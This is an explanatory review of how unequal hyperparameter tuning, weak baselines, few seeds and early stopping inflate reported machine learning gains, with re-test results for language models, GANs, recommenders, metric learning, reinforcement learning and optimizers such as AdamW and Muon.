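# Machine learning gains that vanish under fair tuning, and how much screening ideas could save

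## How methods are compared, and how unequal tuning creates a false gain

Machine learning researchers typically propose a change to how a computer learns from data, compare it with the existing method, and publish if it scores higher. Since the late 2010s, many studies have rerun published methods under one protocol, with equal or disclosed effort spent on finding good settings for each. In these re-tests the reported improvement often shrinks, and sometimes it disappears. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 critical papers from computer vision, language processing, recommender systems and other fields, and found much the same failures in each. This matters more now that AI systems propose and run experiments themselves. Anyone who builds such a system wants to know how often a new idea works, and whether a good judge could reject the bad ones before running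 them.

### The parts of a comparison

A training run produces one model from data. The program starts with random values for the model's parameters and adjusts them step by step to reduce the model's error on examples. The optimizer is the rule for making these adjustments. A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher chooses before the run and that training does not change. The best known is the learning rate, which controls the size of each step.

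The random seed is a number that fixes the random parts of a training run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with slightly different scores. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss (the error that training reduces) had a standard deviation of about 0.008 across five runs of a language model with 300 million parameters. Changing only the starting parameters, or only the data order, produced nearly as much spread as changing both.

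A benchmark is a fixed dataset with a scoring rule, and a field treats better scores on it as a sign of progress on some wider task. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has been a benchmark for image classification. Researchers usually divide the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing hyperparameters, and a test set for the final score. The baseline is the existing method they compare with the new one. The tuning budget is the number of trial runs, or the amount of compute, they use to find good hyperparameters for one method.

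A typical paper trains several versions of each method, picks the best version of each on the validation set, and compares their test scores. If the new method scores higher, the paper claims an improvement. It usually doesn't report how many versions of each method were tried. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues (2019) checked fifty papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. About three quarters reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

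### Why more trials look like a better method

Suppose a method's scores across its possible settings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The best of five randomly chosen settings scores 1.16 points above the mean on average, and the best of fifty about 2.25. If the "baseline" and the "new method" are the same program under two names, but the baseline gets five trials and the new method gets fifty, the results table will show an average gain of about 1.1 points that comes entirely from the extra trials.

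The "new method" will win about 91% of the time. All 55 trials come from one distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best, and 50 of them belong to the new method. This holds for any distribution of scores without ties, not just the normal curve. Retraining the two winners with ten fresh seeds each and printing error bars would not remove the gap, because the 50-trial search really did find a better setting. It found that setting because it ran more trials, so it is a mistake to credit the gap to the method.

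The general expression follows from one observation. Let F(y) be the probability that a single trial scores y or less. If the trials are independent, as they are when a researcher draws settings at random, then all k of them score y or less with probability F(y)^k. With f as the density belonging to F, the expected best of k trials is

E[best of k] = ∫ y · k · F(y)^(k−1) · f(y) dy.

If scores are normally distributed, the expected best score from k trials grows very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of k. It is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean for a hundred trials and 3.24 for a thousand. The first few trials therefore matter most, and a baseline run once at its default settings is at a serious disadvantage even against a method tuned with a modest search.

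Real scores are not quite normally distributed, because every method has a best attainable result. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) trained 1,024 configurations each of a small language model, a fine-tuned language model and an image classifier. Among the better configurations, the score was approximately a quadratic function of the hyperparameters with a definite maximum, plus normally distributed seed noise. On the image classifier, that noise had a standard deviation of only about 0.12 percentage points. Once a search gets near the maximum, further trials add little. The 1.1 points are therefore an illustration, and the actual size of a false gain depends on how wide the search is and how close each method has come to its best attainable result.

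### Reporting performance by budget

To remedy this, Dodge and colleagues proposed replacing the single reported score with a curve that shows the expected validation score of the best model found as a function of the number of trials. The curve requires no extra experiments. A researcher who has run B random trials sorts the scores from worst to best, gives the i-th score the weight (i/B)^k − ((i−1)/B)^k, and adds up the weighted scores to estimate the best of k. Two identical methods then have the same curve, apart from sampling error. At five trials, the expected best score is 1.16 for both, so the comparison no longer shows a false gain.

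The curves also show that which method is better can depend on the number of tuning trials. On a task of sorting film reviews into five grades of sentiment, Dodge and colleagues gave fifty trials each to logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and to a convolutional neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy below ten trials, but the network did better with larger budgets. For BiDAF, a well-known question-answering model, they estimated that random search would need 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics processor, for its expected score to match the published one. The original paper did not report how the model's settings were chosen.

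Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, confirmed that the weighted-sum estimate is slightly too low on average, though in their simulation it came closer to the truth than an unbiased alternative. The estimate's unreliability with few trials is a more serious problem. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, compared two text classifiers using 25 trials of each, then repeated the analysis with a different 25. Only one of the two sets of curves showed one classifier overtaking the other, and neither set gave any sign of this uncertainty. To show it, the researchers drew confidence bands around each curve. With 48 trials per model, the bands for the language model DeBERTaV3 did not overlap those for its predecessor, DeBERTa, which is strong evidence of a real improvement at every budget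 they examined.

A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still be useful. If the method with fewer trials wins, giving it more would not reverse the result. The cause is unclear only when the method with more trials wins. Dodge and colleagues admit that an equal number of trials does not guarantee fairness either. Researchers may have years of experience with a popular method and know which ranges to search, while they must guess the ranges for an unfamiliar one.

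In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020) define an optimizer as an update rule together with a probability distribution from which to draw its hyperparameters, so knowledge of where to search is part of the method. They train many models with settings drawn from that distribution. They then repeatedly pick a random batch of these models, as many as the tuning budget allows, record the best result in each batch, and average those results. An optimizer whose best setting is excellent but hard to find will do badly at small budgets, and they count that against it.

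Across nine tasks, the Adam optimizer with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to give the best result at every tuning budget. Variants of stochastic gradient descent, an older and simpler optimizer, trailed it by about 20% at small budgets and 10% at large ones. A method that wins when each method gets five trials may therefore win because it is easier to tune. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't show that the method would still be ahead after a thorough search.

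### Four sources of false gain

The most common fault is an under-tuned baseline. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) examined a training recipe that many papers on new optimizers had used for AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. On a model with 100 million parameters, raising the learning rate alone gave up to a twofold speedup, meaning the baseline reached the same result with as little as half the data. Papers on several new optimizers had claimed a twofold speedup over AdamW. Tuning the baseline doesn't always remove the whole gain. In *Tabular Foundation Models vs Tuned Gradient Boosting for Telecom Churn* (2026), tuning the older method on one shopping dataset cut a new model's lead from 6.1 points to 4.0.

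A second fault is copying settings from one method to another. A setting that suits one method can work badly for the next, even though holding hyperparameters fixed looks like good experimental control. Wen and colleagues found that Lion, an optimizer closely related to AdamW, did best with a weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters during training) of about 0.6, against about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. Copying an old score can also mislead. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (Vysyaraju, Duvvuri and colleagues, 2026) studied recipes that give different layers of an image network different learning rates. One set of recipes appeared to gain 9.0 points over accuracies stored in a database of models, but the gain became a loss of 3.9 points when the researchers retrained the baselines themselves.

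Using too few seeds can also produce a false gain by chance. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much scores on five tasks varied with the seeds, the sampling of the data and the hyperparameter search. The total variation was about as large as the typical published improvement. In their simulations, comparing a single run of each method led to picking a winner about 10% of the time when the methods were equally good, and missed about 75% of the differences that mattered.

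The usual precaution of rerunning with new starting parameters helped less than one would hope. Even in the most favourable of their tasks, any number of such reruns was only about as informative as two full repetitions of the experiment, tuning included. Reruns also take a lot of computing at large scale. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) mostly reports single runs, because its experiments on three-billion-parameter models alone used about a trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. Three seeds on the most important configuration gave gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, which is reassuring for that configuration.

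The last source of false gains is comparing methods before training has ended. Researchers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers changed as this happened. With some methods, the loss falls quickly at first and then levels off. Vysyaraju and colleagues found that on the image network GoogLeNet, a layerwise recipe led by 8.9 points after one pass through the data but trailed by 0.7 near the hundredth. On another network, ConvNeXt, the recipe was still 3.4 points ahead at the end. Tuning the baseline for this network meant using a different optimizer as well as a better learning rate, and the recipe then finished 2.4 points behind.

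Tuning on the test set, which textbooks warn against, seems to harm rankings less than any of these. Across five benchmarks, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) found that it raised scores by no more than the ordinary variation between runs and rarely changed the order of the models, probably because every model received the same unfair help.

### Three different success rates

A re-test measures the claim survival rate, which is the share of published improvements that remain when tested again. This differs from the trial success rate, the share of ideas actually run that improve on the current best version, whether or not anyone publishes them. It also differs from the adoption rate, the share of ideas that end up in large-scale training. In an invented example, a field runs 1,000 ideas, of which 50 beat the current best. Researchers publish 60 claims, 30 of these survive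 a re-test, and three ideas reach large-scale training. The claim survival rate is 50%, the trial success rate 5% and the adoption rate 0.3%. Even when most gains in a field vanish in a re-test, we can infer little about how many ideas fail or get adopted without some account of what researchers chose to publish and what companies chose to use.

The choice of rate greatly changes the estimate of how much an automated researcher could save by judging ideas before running them. It would be judging raw candidates, not published claims, so the trial success rate limits its savings. In the imaginary field, a perfect judge would skip 95% of the runs, but someone who mistook the claim survival rate for the trial success rate would expect it to skip only half. Using the adoption rate would overestimate the savings, since an idea can work and still go unused because it is awkward to build or helps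 only small models. The trial success rate can itself be misleading when measured in a research loop, where an AI agent repeatedly proposes a change to training code, runs it and keeps it if the score improves. Vysyaraju and colleagues note that such systems already report the best of many short trials against a published starting recipe. The search has a large budget, the baseline gets little or no tuning, and the comparison often ends early, so the loop can record a high trial success rate while finding very little.

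## Re-tests of language models, image generators, metric learning and other fields

The best-known re-tests, published between 2017 and 2021, had mixed results, although people usually cite them as showing that new methods were no better than old ones. Some newer methods lost to a well-tuned baseline, others kept a lead much smaller than originally reported, and a few kept nearly all of their published lead. The results also depend on how researchers ran the re-test. Some tuned every method afresh, some tuned only the old methods, and some held all settings fixed.

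### Tuning every method with the same budget

A language model of the kind in use in 2017 predicts the next word of a text. The usual baseline was the LSTM, a network design from 1997 that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Researchers had reported better scores for two newer designs: the recurrent highway network, and a design called NAS that an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, gave all three the same number of parameters and ran an automatic tuner on each until the results stopped improving. For one LSTM this took about 1,500 trials. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. These are the scores on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, for models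 with 24 to 28 million parameters:

| Design | Published perplexity | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM gained most from tuning and went from last place to first. Reruns with new seeds suggested that a gap of 1.0 is real, so both newer designs were worse than the baseline on this dataset. The LSTM won by more on Wikitext-2, which is about twice the size. On Enwik8, where the models predict single characters, it tied with the highway network. Neither matched the best published highway-network score there, but that model had trained for about ten times as long.

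A re-test can also favour its authors' preferred method, and Melis and colleagues admit they cannot rule out that their setup suited LSTMs. They think it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it well, leaving less to gain. Another group tuned its own LSTM in the same year and reached a perplexity of 57.3, so one laboratory's setup is unlikely to explain the LSTM's strong results.

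Some recent inventions still helped when re-tested. Using the same word representations for input and output lowered perplexity by 2.4 to 6.0 points, and a recent form of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) lowered it by 1.6 to 9.5 points. Both work with the LSTM and the highway network.

A re-test of image generators had a similar result in the same year. A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a network that produces images with one that learns to tell them from real ones. Most new variants changed only the loss. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared seven losses on four datasets of small images. They tried 100 random settings for each loss on each dataset and retrained the best setting 50 times with new seeds. Their score measures how far the statistics of the generated images are from those of real images, so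 lower is again better. They found no evidence that any variant consistently beat the non-saturating GAN from the original GAN paper.

That conclusion depends heavily on the word "consistently". Here are the average scores for the baseline and two variants of the Wasserstein GAN, a loss from 2017:

| Loss | Digits | Clothes | Objects | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN (baseline) | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
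| Wasserstein GAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

The plain Wasserstein GAN matched or beat the baseline on all four datasets, and on clothes and faces its lead was much larger than the variation between seeds. The version with a gradient penalty scored almost half as much as the baseline on faces, where lower is better, but three times as much on digits. Both seem to count as gains that survived on some datasets.

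When Lucic and colleagues chose the search ranges on one dataset and reused them on the others, the baseline still performed well, while the Wasserstein GAN was more sensitive to the change. With small budgets, they found no statistically significant difference between any of the losses. They also warn that they used essentially one network on easy images, and that larger networks on harder images might show bigger differences between the methods.

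Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a search with one photograph of a bird finds others of the same species. Papers in this field often reported more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) traced some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 paper that had trained the old losses on only a small part of the image pairs available in each batch. Later papers copied those scores. Other papers had switched to a better network when they introduced a new loss. One widely cited 2017 paper used a network that scored 48.7% on a bird dataset before any metric learning, while the network its competitors had used scored 41.1%.

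"A Metric Learning Reality Check" re-tested 14 methods on the same network, with 50 rounds of automatic search for each method's settings. Each setting was checked on four different divisions of the training classes, and the best one was run ten times. On bird photos, the nearest image under the contrastive loss was a correct match 68.1% of the time, and no newer method did better. On cars, the best newer loss reached 85.5%, compared with 81.8% for the contrastive loss. On a large set of online products, the figures were 76.2% and 73.1%. The confidence intervals were at most about half a point either way, so these gains are real, but they are relative improvements of only 4% or 5%, while papers had reported over 100%.

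CosFace and ArcFace, the winners on cars and products, came from face recognition, and metric learning papers had consistently left them out of their comparisons. Shared settings can hurt a method even when all methods get equal search budgets. FastAP, a loss from 2019, did worse than the contrastive loss on all three datasets when every method processed 32 images at a time. With 256 images at a time, it did about as well as the rest on birds.

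Methods can also tie because the network and the dataset limit accuracy to, say, about 70%, which even a better loss cannot exceed. Musgrave and colleagues leave open how much such limits explain their methods' similar scores. The gains on cars and products show that accuracy could still improve at least somewhat on those datasets, but a tie on birds is weak evidence that the newer losses would also tie on a harder task or with a stronger network.

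### Tuning only the old methods

A recommender system predicts which films, products or articles a person will choose. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach searched four conference series for papers from 2015 to 2018 that applied deep learning to this task. They found 18 but could reproduce the results of only seven with reasonable effort. They compared these seven with simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had chosen, and tried 35 settings for each simple method that could be tuned. Six of the seven did not consistently beat the simple methods.

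Some methods did no better than recommending the most popular items to everyone. On one set of product ratings, that simple approach put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, against 42% for a neural method called CMN. Another method, SpectralCF, found 50% more of the relevant films than the best baseline, but only on the training and test split that its authors had shared, in which the test films were much more popular than a random split would produce. On new random splits, it did about as well as recommending the most popular films, and far worse than the nearest-neighbour methods.

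Other failures were close to ties. On Pinterest data, NeuMF, a neural method that later papers often used as a baseline, put the right item in the top five 70.2% of the time, compared with 71.1% for the best simple method. On film ratings, it clearly beat all the simple methods and lost only to SLIM, a linear model from 2011. These results refute a claim to have advanced the state of the art, but they hardly show that the idea was bad.

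The exception was Mult-VAE, a neural network that compresses a user's history and reconstructs it. The original paper reported a lead of about 3% over the best baseline. In the re-test, Mult-VAE beat the simple methods by 10% to 20% and a freshly tuned SLIM by up to 5% on the original measures. On one of those measures, which rewards putting relevant items near the top, the lead over SLIM was very small on Netflix data and disappeared for shorter lists.

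A longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), similarly found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

One objection to the 2019 conference study is that it generally tuned only one side. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues mostly ran the neural methods with their published settings, which is reasonable for the same code and data, but they ran a new search for the baselines. Each neural method also had to beat several simple methods at once, and comparing one method with the best of five gives the simple methods extra chances to win, just as extra trials do. This probably explains some of the near-ties, but not why a neural method would lose to a list of popular items.

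Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, re-tested plain matrix factorization on MovieLens 10M, a set of film ratings long used as a benchmark. Matrix factorization describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts ratings from these. With careful setup, it beat the published result of every newer method. The newer methods might also have improved with the same care, so this result discredits the published comparisons more than the methods themselves.

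Rendle and colleagues also recall how much work it took to get good results from simple methods during the Netflix Prize, an open contest to predict film ratings. They recommend trusting only benchmarks on which a whole community has tuned the baselines. If they are right, even a baseline that gets 35 trials in a re-test may fall short of its best, and some of the gains that survived would then shrink further with more tuning.

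### Holding the settings fixed

Nearly all of today's language models are based on the Transformer, a network design from 2017 that soon displaced the LSTM. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the Transformer in one code base, compared them with a 223-million-parameter baseline, and found that most did not help. They kept the same hyperparameters for nearly every variant because they wanted to find changes that help whatever the settings.

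Of the 51 variants in the results, 15 finished the main training stage with a lower loss than the baseline, some by no more than the usual variation between runs. Five of the 15 are versions of the gated linear unit, in which one part of a layer controls how much of another part passes through. The best of these, SwiGLU, lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.789 and raised the average score on a set of language-understanding tests from 71.7 to 76.0, at almost the same speed. RMS normalization, a simpler way to keep a network's internal signals in range, improved both the loss and the speed. The Switch Transformer had the lowest loss, 1.758. It has about five times as many parameters as the baseline but uses only some of them for each word.

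Fixed settings can handicap a method, as with Lion and AdamW. To see how much this mattered, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one failed variant, the Universal Transformer. Its loss after a short training run fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182. They also argue that if settings were the main problem, the shared settings would have happened to suit a few variants. This argument is weaker than it looks because the shared settings came from T5, an earlier model with almost the same design as the baseline, so they were most likely to suit variants close to the baseline. The small changes did in fact do well.

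Some of the variants that held up came from the re-test's own authors. Noam Shazeer had proposed SwiGLU, and William Fedus the Switch Transformer. Narang and colleagues point out that several successful variants also came from the code base they used. To guard against errors, they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code. All six who replied confirmed that it was correct. SwiGLU and RMS normalization are now standard in model families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral, which supports at least two of the results.

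Zhao, Lu and colleagues therefore include both in the baseline of *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), which repeats the exercise with newer proposals and larger models. They trained 19 variants with 1.2 billion parameters, again without tuning each one, and compared average accuracy on 12 tests. Three runs of the baseline with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. Six variants beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, seven showed no clear difference, and six were clearly worse.

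With 19 comparisons, one or two will probably look good by luck. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence the more comparisons one makes. Two variants passed, Softpick and HybridNorm. Softpick, which removes small attention weights (the weights that set how much each word draws on the others), gained 0.9 points. HybridNorm's training broke down with all three seeds when they moved to three billion parameters.

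Only one of the 19 changes passed this strict test, but the results at three billion parameters suggest a more favorable reading. All seven promising variants that completed training at that size beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, and each gained at least as much as it had at 1.2 billion parameters. The largest gain came from a combination that the strict test had rejected because it did not clearly beat the baseline at the smaller size.

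Only one baseline was run at the larger size, and if that run was unlucky, all seven measured gains are too high. But if seeds matter about as much as they did in the smaller models, bad luck would explain only a few tenths of a point. Most of the seven ideas probably offer a small real benefit, although three share a component, so their successes are not all independent. When a re-test uses few seeds, failing a strict test is poor evidence that an idea does nothing.

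A shared code base can also misrepresent a method. HyperConnections, which adds extra connections between layers, scored 2.0 points below the baseline at the smaller size and broke down at the larger one. But the shared code did not support part of the original design, and the method's inventors had reported success with a much larger model. Measuring only loss can also hide failures. Replacing the usual attention formula with a sigmoid function raised the loss by only 2.4%, but accuracy on the 12 tests fell by 16 points.

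### How rankings move with the number of trials and datasets

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, warned that randomness in the test environments and in the methods makes reported results hard to interpret. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, studied the problem on a much larger scale in offline learning, where the program learns only from recorded behaviour. They trained 162,864 policies (programs that choose actions) for ten algorithms and 114 datasets, usually with about 200 settings for each algorithm on each dataset. This took nearly a million hours of graphics-processor time.

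With settings based on the original papers, the algorithm BCQ ranked above IQL across 49 datasets, but after tuning IQL ranked higher. On tasks such as controlling simulated robots, most of the improvement in scores came within the first 25 to 50 tuning trials, but the ranking took longer to settle. On Atari video games, the ranking was mostly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising.

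By this measure, the 35 trials in the recommender re-test and the 50 in metric learning were probably enough to find good settings, but perhaps too few to rank methods that are nearly equal. This comparison is rough because methods with more hyperparameters need longer searches. Extra seeds would not make up for a short search, since Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more between settings than between seeds for 92% of algorithm-dataset pairs.

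Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, trains a program to copy the recorded actions. Earlier comparisons had often placed it near the bottom, but after tuning it ranked near the middle on the control tasks, and a version that copies only the more successful recordings came first on Atari. ACT, a more elaborate method that predicts short sequences of actions, was the best overall on the control tasks, though other methods beat it on several groups of datasets. CQL, a popular algorithm that makes cautious estimates of future reward, came last on the control tasks and third on Atari. The researchers also ran CQL's original implementation on the control tasks to check that their own code was not at fault, and it performed about as well as theirs.

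The choice of datasets can decide a comparison even when every method is well tuned. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets from their 57 control datasets. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both of their summary measures in about 25% of subsets with ten datasets and about 15% of those with 20. By searching the subsets, they could find a benchmark of 10 to 12 datasets that put any one of three algorithms first.

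When researchers have too few datasets in common, a re-test may not be able to rank their methods. Pruning removes parameters from a trained network to make it smaller. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) collected results from 81 papers and found that the lack of standard benchmarks and measures made it hard to compare pruning methods or to say how far the field had progressed. The title of a later paper, *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023), suggests that the problem lasted.

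The re-tests of LSTMs, GANs and metric learning used only three or four datasets each, so their rankings of closely matched methods may partly depend on which datasets were used. The choice of datasets matters much less for their finding that published gains were too large. When papers report that accuracy has doubled and a fair comparison on the same three datasets shows a gain of at most 5%, using different datasets is unlikely to close the gap.

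## Re-tests of optimizers, efficient training and fine-tuning

Papers on training methods usually claim savings, such as an equally good model from half the data or half the computing time. Many of these savings were smaller in re-tests since 2020, and researchers still disagree about how much of them remains in large models.

### What an optimizer does

At each training step, the program takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, how much the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. The simplest optimizer moves each parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the error. AdamW also keeps two running averages for each parameter. If w is the parameter, g its gradient, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay, the rule at step t is

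m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²

w_{t+1} = w_t − η m_t / (√v_t + ε) − η λ w_t

apart from a small correction in the first steps. The average m smooths out the noise between batches, and v tracks the typical size of the squared gradient. Dividing by √v gives parameters with small gradients about as large a step as those with large ones. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly older gradients fade, ε prevents division by zero, and the last term shrinks the parameter slightly.

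AdamW is a scalar method, which adjusts each parameter separately. But most of a language model's parameters sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another, and matrix methods make use of this structure. Muon, an optimizer from 2024, averages the gradients of a whole matrix over training steps. The resulting matrix M can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and Σ holds M's strength along each. Muon drops Σ and uses UVᵀ as its update, so it moves equally far along every direction.

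For example, suppose the gradient of a two-by-two matrix is always 3 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Its strength is 4 along one direction and 2 along the other. Without weight decay, AdamW's step approaches a matrix of four equal numbers, which acts only along the stronger direction. Muon's step has equal numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it acts equally along both.

Computing an exact decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Shampoo, an older matrix method, multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built from past gradients. Soap finds the same directions as Shampoo and applies Adam's rule along them.

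### Early re-tests and the decayed learning rate

By 2020 researchers had proposed more than a hundred optimizers for neural networks. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) tested 15 popular ones on eight problems, with tuning budgets from one run at the default settings to 75 trials. Across 53,760 training runs, no optimizer clearly won, and the newer methods did not consistently beat Adam. Trying several optimizers at their defaults worked about as well as tuning a single one. The problems were small, though, and Muon did not yet exist, so these results are not evidence about today's matrix methods.

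*No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) tested a wider range of ways to save compute. Layer stacking trains a shallow network, copies its layers to make a deeper one, and continues training. Layer dropping skips some layers at random. Two data-selection methods, selective backprop and RHO loss, try to train only on the most useful examples. The paper also tested two optimizers, Lion and Sophia. The researchers trained the language models BERT and T5 for 6, 12 or 24 hours with each method, adjusting the times so that runs on different hardware were comparable.

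Kaddour and colleagues found that after 24 hours, no method did better than ordinary training on the language tasks they used for evaluation. Layer stacking helped in short runs. With T5, it scored 38.9 on a set of instruction-following tasks after six hours, against 34.2 for the baseline. After 12 hours the scores were 39.2 and 38.3, and after 24 hours the baseline led by 39.5 to 38.9. The data-selection methods need extra computation to choose their examples, but the baseline matched them even when that computation wasn't counted.

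The baseline did well largely because its learning rate had time to decay fully, and models usually reach their best performance only then. Suppose a researcher trains the baseline and a faster method for 100,000 steps each. The faster method finishes in eight hours and the baseline in ten, with the same final score. At eight hours the baseline is behind, so the researcher reports a speedup. But the baseline's learning rate is still too high at that point, and a baseline scheduled to finish in eight hours might have done just as well. Kaddour and colleagues found this fault in the original papers on layer stacking, layer dropping, selective backprop and Sophia.

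Their results for the two optimizers are less convincing. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, BERT scored 71.4 with Lion and 72.3 with Sophia after 24 hours, compared with 77.9 for the baseline. These gaps seem too large to be typical, since Wen and colleagues later found that Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW. The setup may have suited Lion badly.

### Eleven optimizers with careful tuning

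The study by Wen and colleagues, first released in 2025 and revised in October 2026, is the most thorough test of recent optimizers for language models. Their inventors had claimed speedups over AdamW of 1.4 times for Soap and 2 times for Sophia, Muon, Mars and several others. Tuning only the learning rate of a common AdamW baseline could produce as large a speedup. In one small setting, the best learning rate was 0.008, compared with 0.0006 in that baseline.

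Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They also varied the amount of training data from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a fixed compute budget. A full search at every size would have been too expensive, so they tuned in three phases:

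1. In six small settings, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped.
2. They then picked out the hyperparameters whose best values changed with the size of the model or the amount of data, and tuned only these in six larger settings.
3. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they fitted a formula to the best values found so far and used its predictions.

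To turn a difference in loss into a speedup, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the amount of training data. If another optimizer reached some loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion according to the curve, the speedup was 1.3.

The best speedup over AdamW was about 1.4x, well short of 2x, and it came on the smallest models. Matrix methods such as Muon, Soap and Kron reached about 1.3x on models below 520 million parameters, while scalar methods averaged less than 1.2x. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup from Muon and Soap fell to about 1.1x. NAdamW did just as well at that size, although it differs from AdamW only in giving the latest gradient more weight. The small remaining gain in loss did not improve benchmark scores. With the most training data, AdamW averaged 67.2% on ten benchmarks and Muon averaged 67.0%.

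Some inflated claims had causes other than a badly tuned baseline. Sophia's inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than usual. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below half a billion parameters. Soap's inventors had searched separately for good AdamW settings, and their claim of 1.4 was among the closest to what the re-test found.

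The ranking of the optimizers changed easily. In one setting, doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value removed its lead over Mars. The ranking also shifted while the learning rate was falling, and some loss curves crossed more than once. Muon was the best matrix method with up to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times.

### Why another benchmark ranks Muon lower

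Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a similar comparison at about the same time and reached a different ranking. They trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters. The best optimizers on the largest models were Mars and AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower-moving average of the gradients to AdamW. Both are scalar methods and clearly beat Muon.

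Wen and colleagues suggest that batch size explains much of the disagreement. Semenov and colleagues used batches of about 20,000 to 130,000 tokens on their small models, while Wen and colleagues never used fewer than 400,000. A small batch gives a noisy gradient, which favors methods that average more heavily. In larger batches the noise matters less, and Muon's more even steps can help more. The results of Semenov and colleagues support this only in part. Mars did badly with their small batches and much better with their larger ones, but AdEMAMix led with both.

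Batch size cannot be the whole explanation, because the 720-million-parameter models used batches of about a million tokens. For those models, Semenov and colleagues relied more on settings from smaller ones and used learning rates between 0.001 and 0.002. Wen and colleagues preferred 0.004 to 0.008 on a model of similar size, and they tuned a separate rate for the parts of the model that Muon does not handle.

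The version of Muon also matters. The original applied no weight decay to some parameters, and Semenov and colleagues found that D-Muon, a variant that applies it to all of them, was much better at every size they tried. D-Muon came first in their shortest small-batch runs, though AdEMAMix overtook it in longer ones. Two careful groups can therefore rank the same methods differently even when neither has neglected the baseline. Nobody has yet run both protocols on the same models to settle the matter.

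### Whether the speedup really shrinks with size

The fall from 1.4 to 1.1 is the most discouraging result for new optimizers. Wen and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a seven-billion-parameter model and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW. If this is right, a gain measured on a small model may disappear on a large one.

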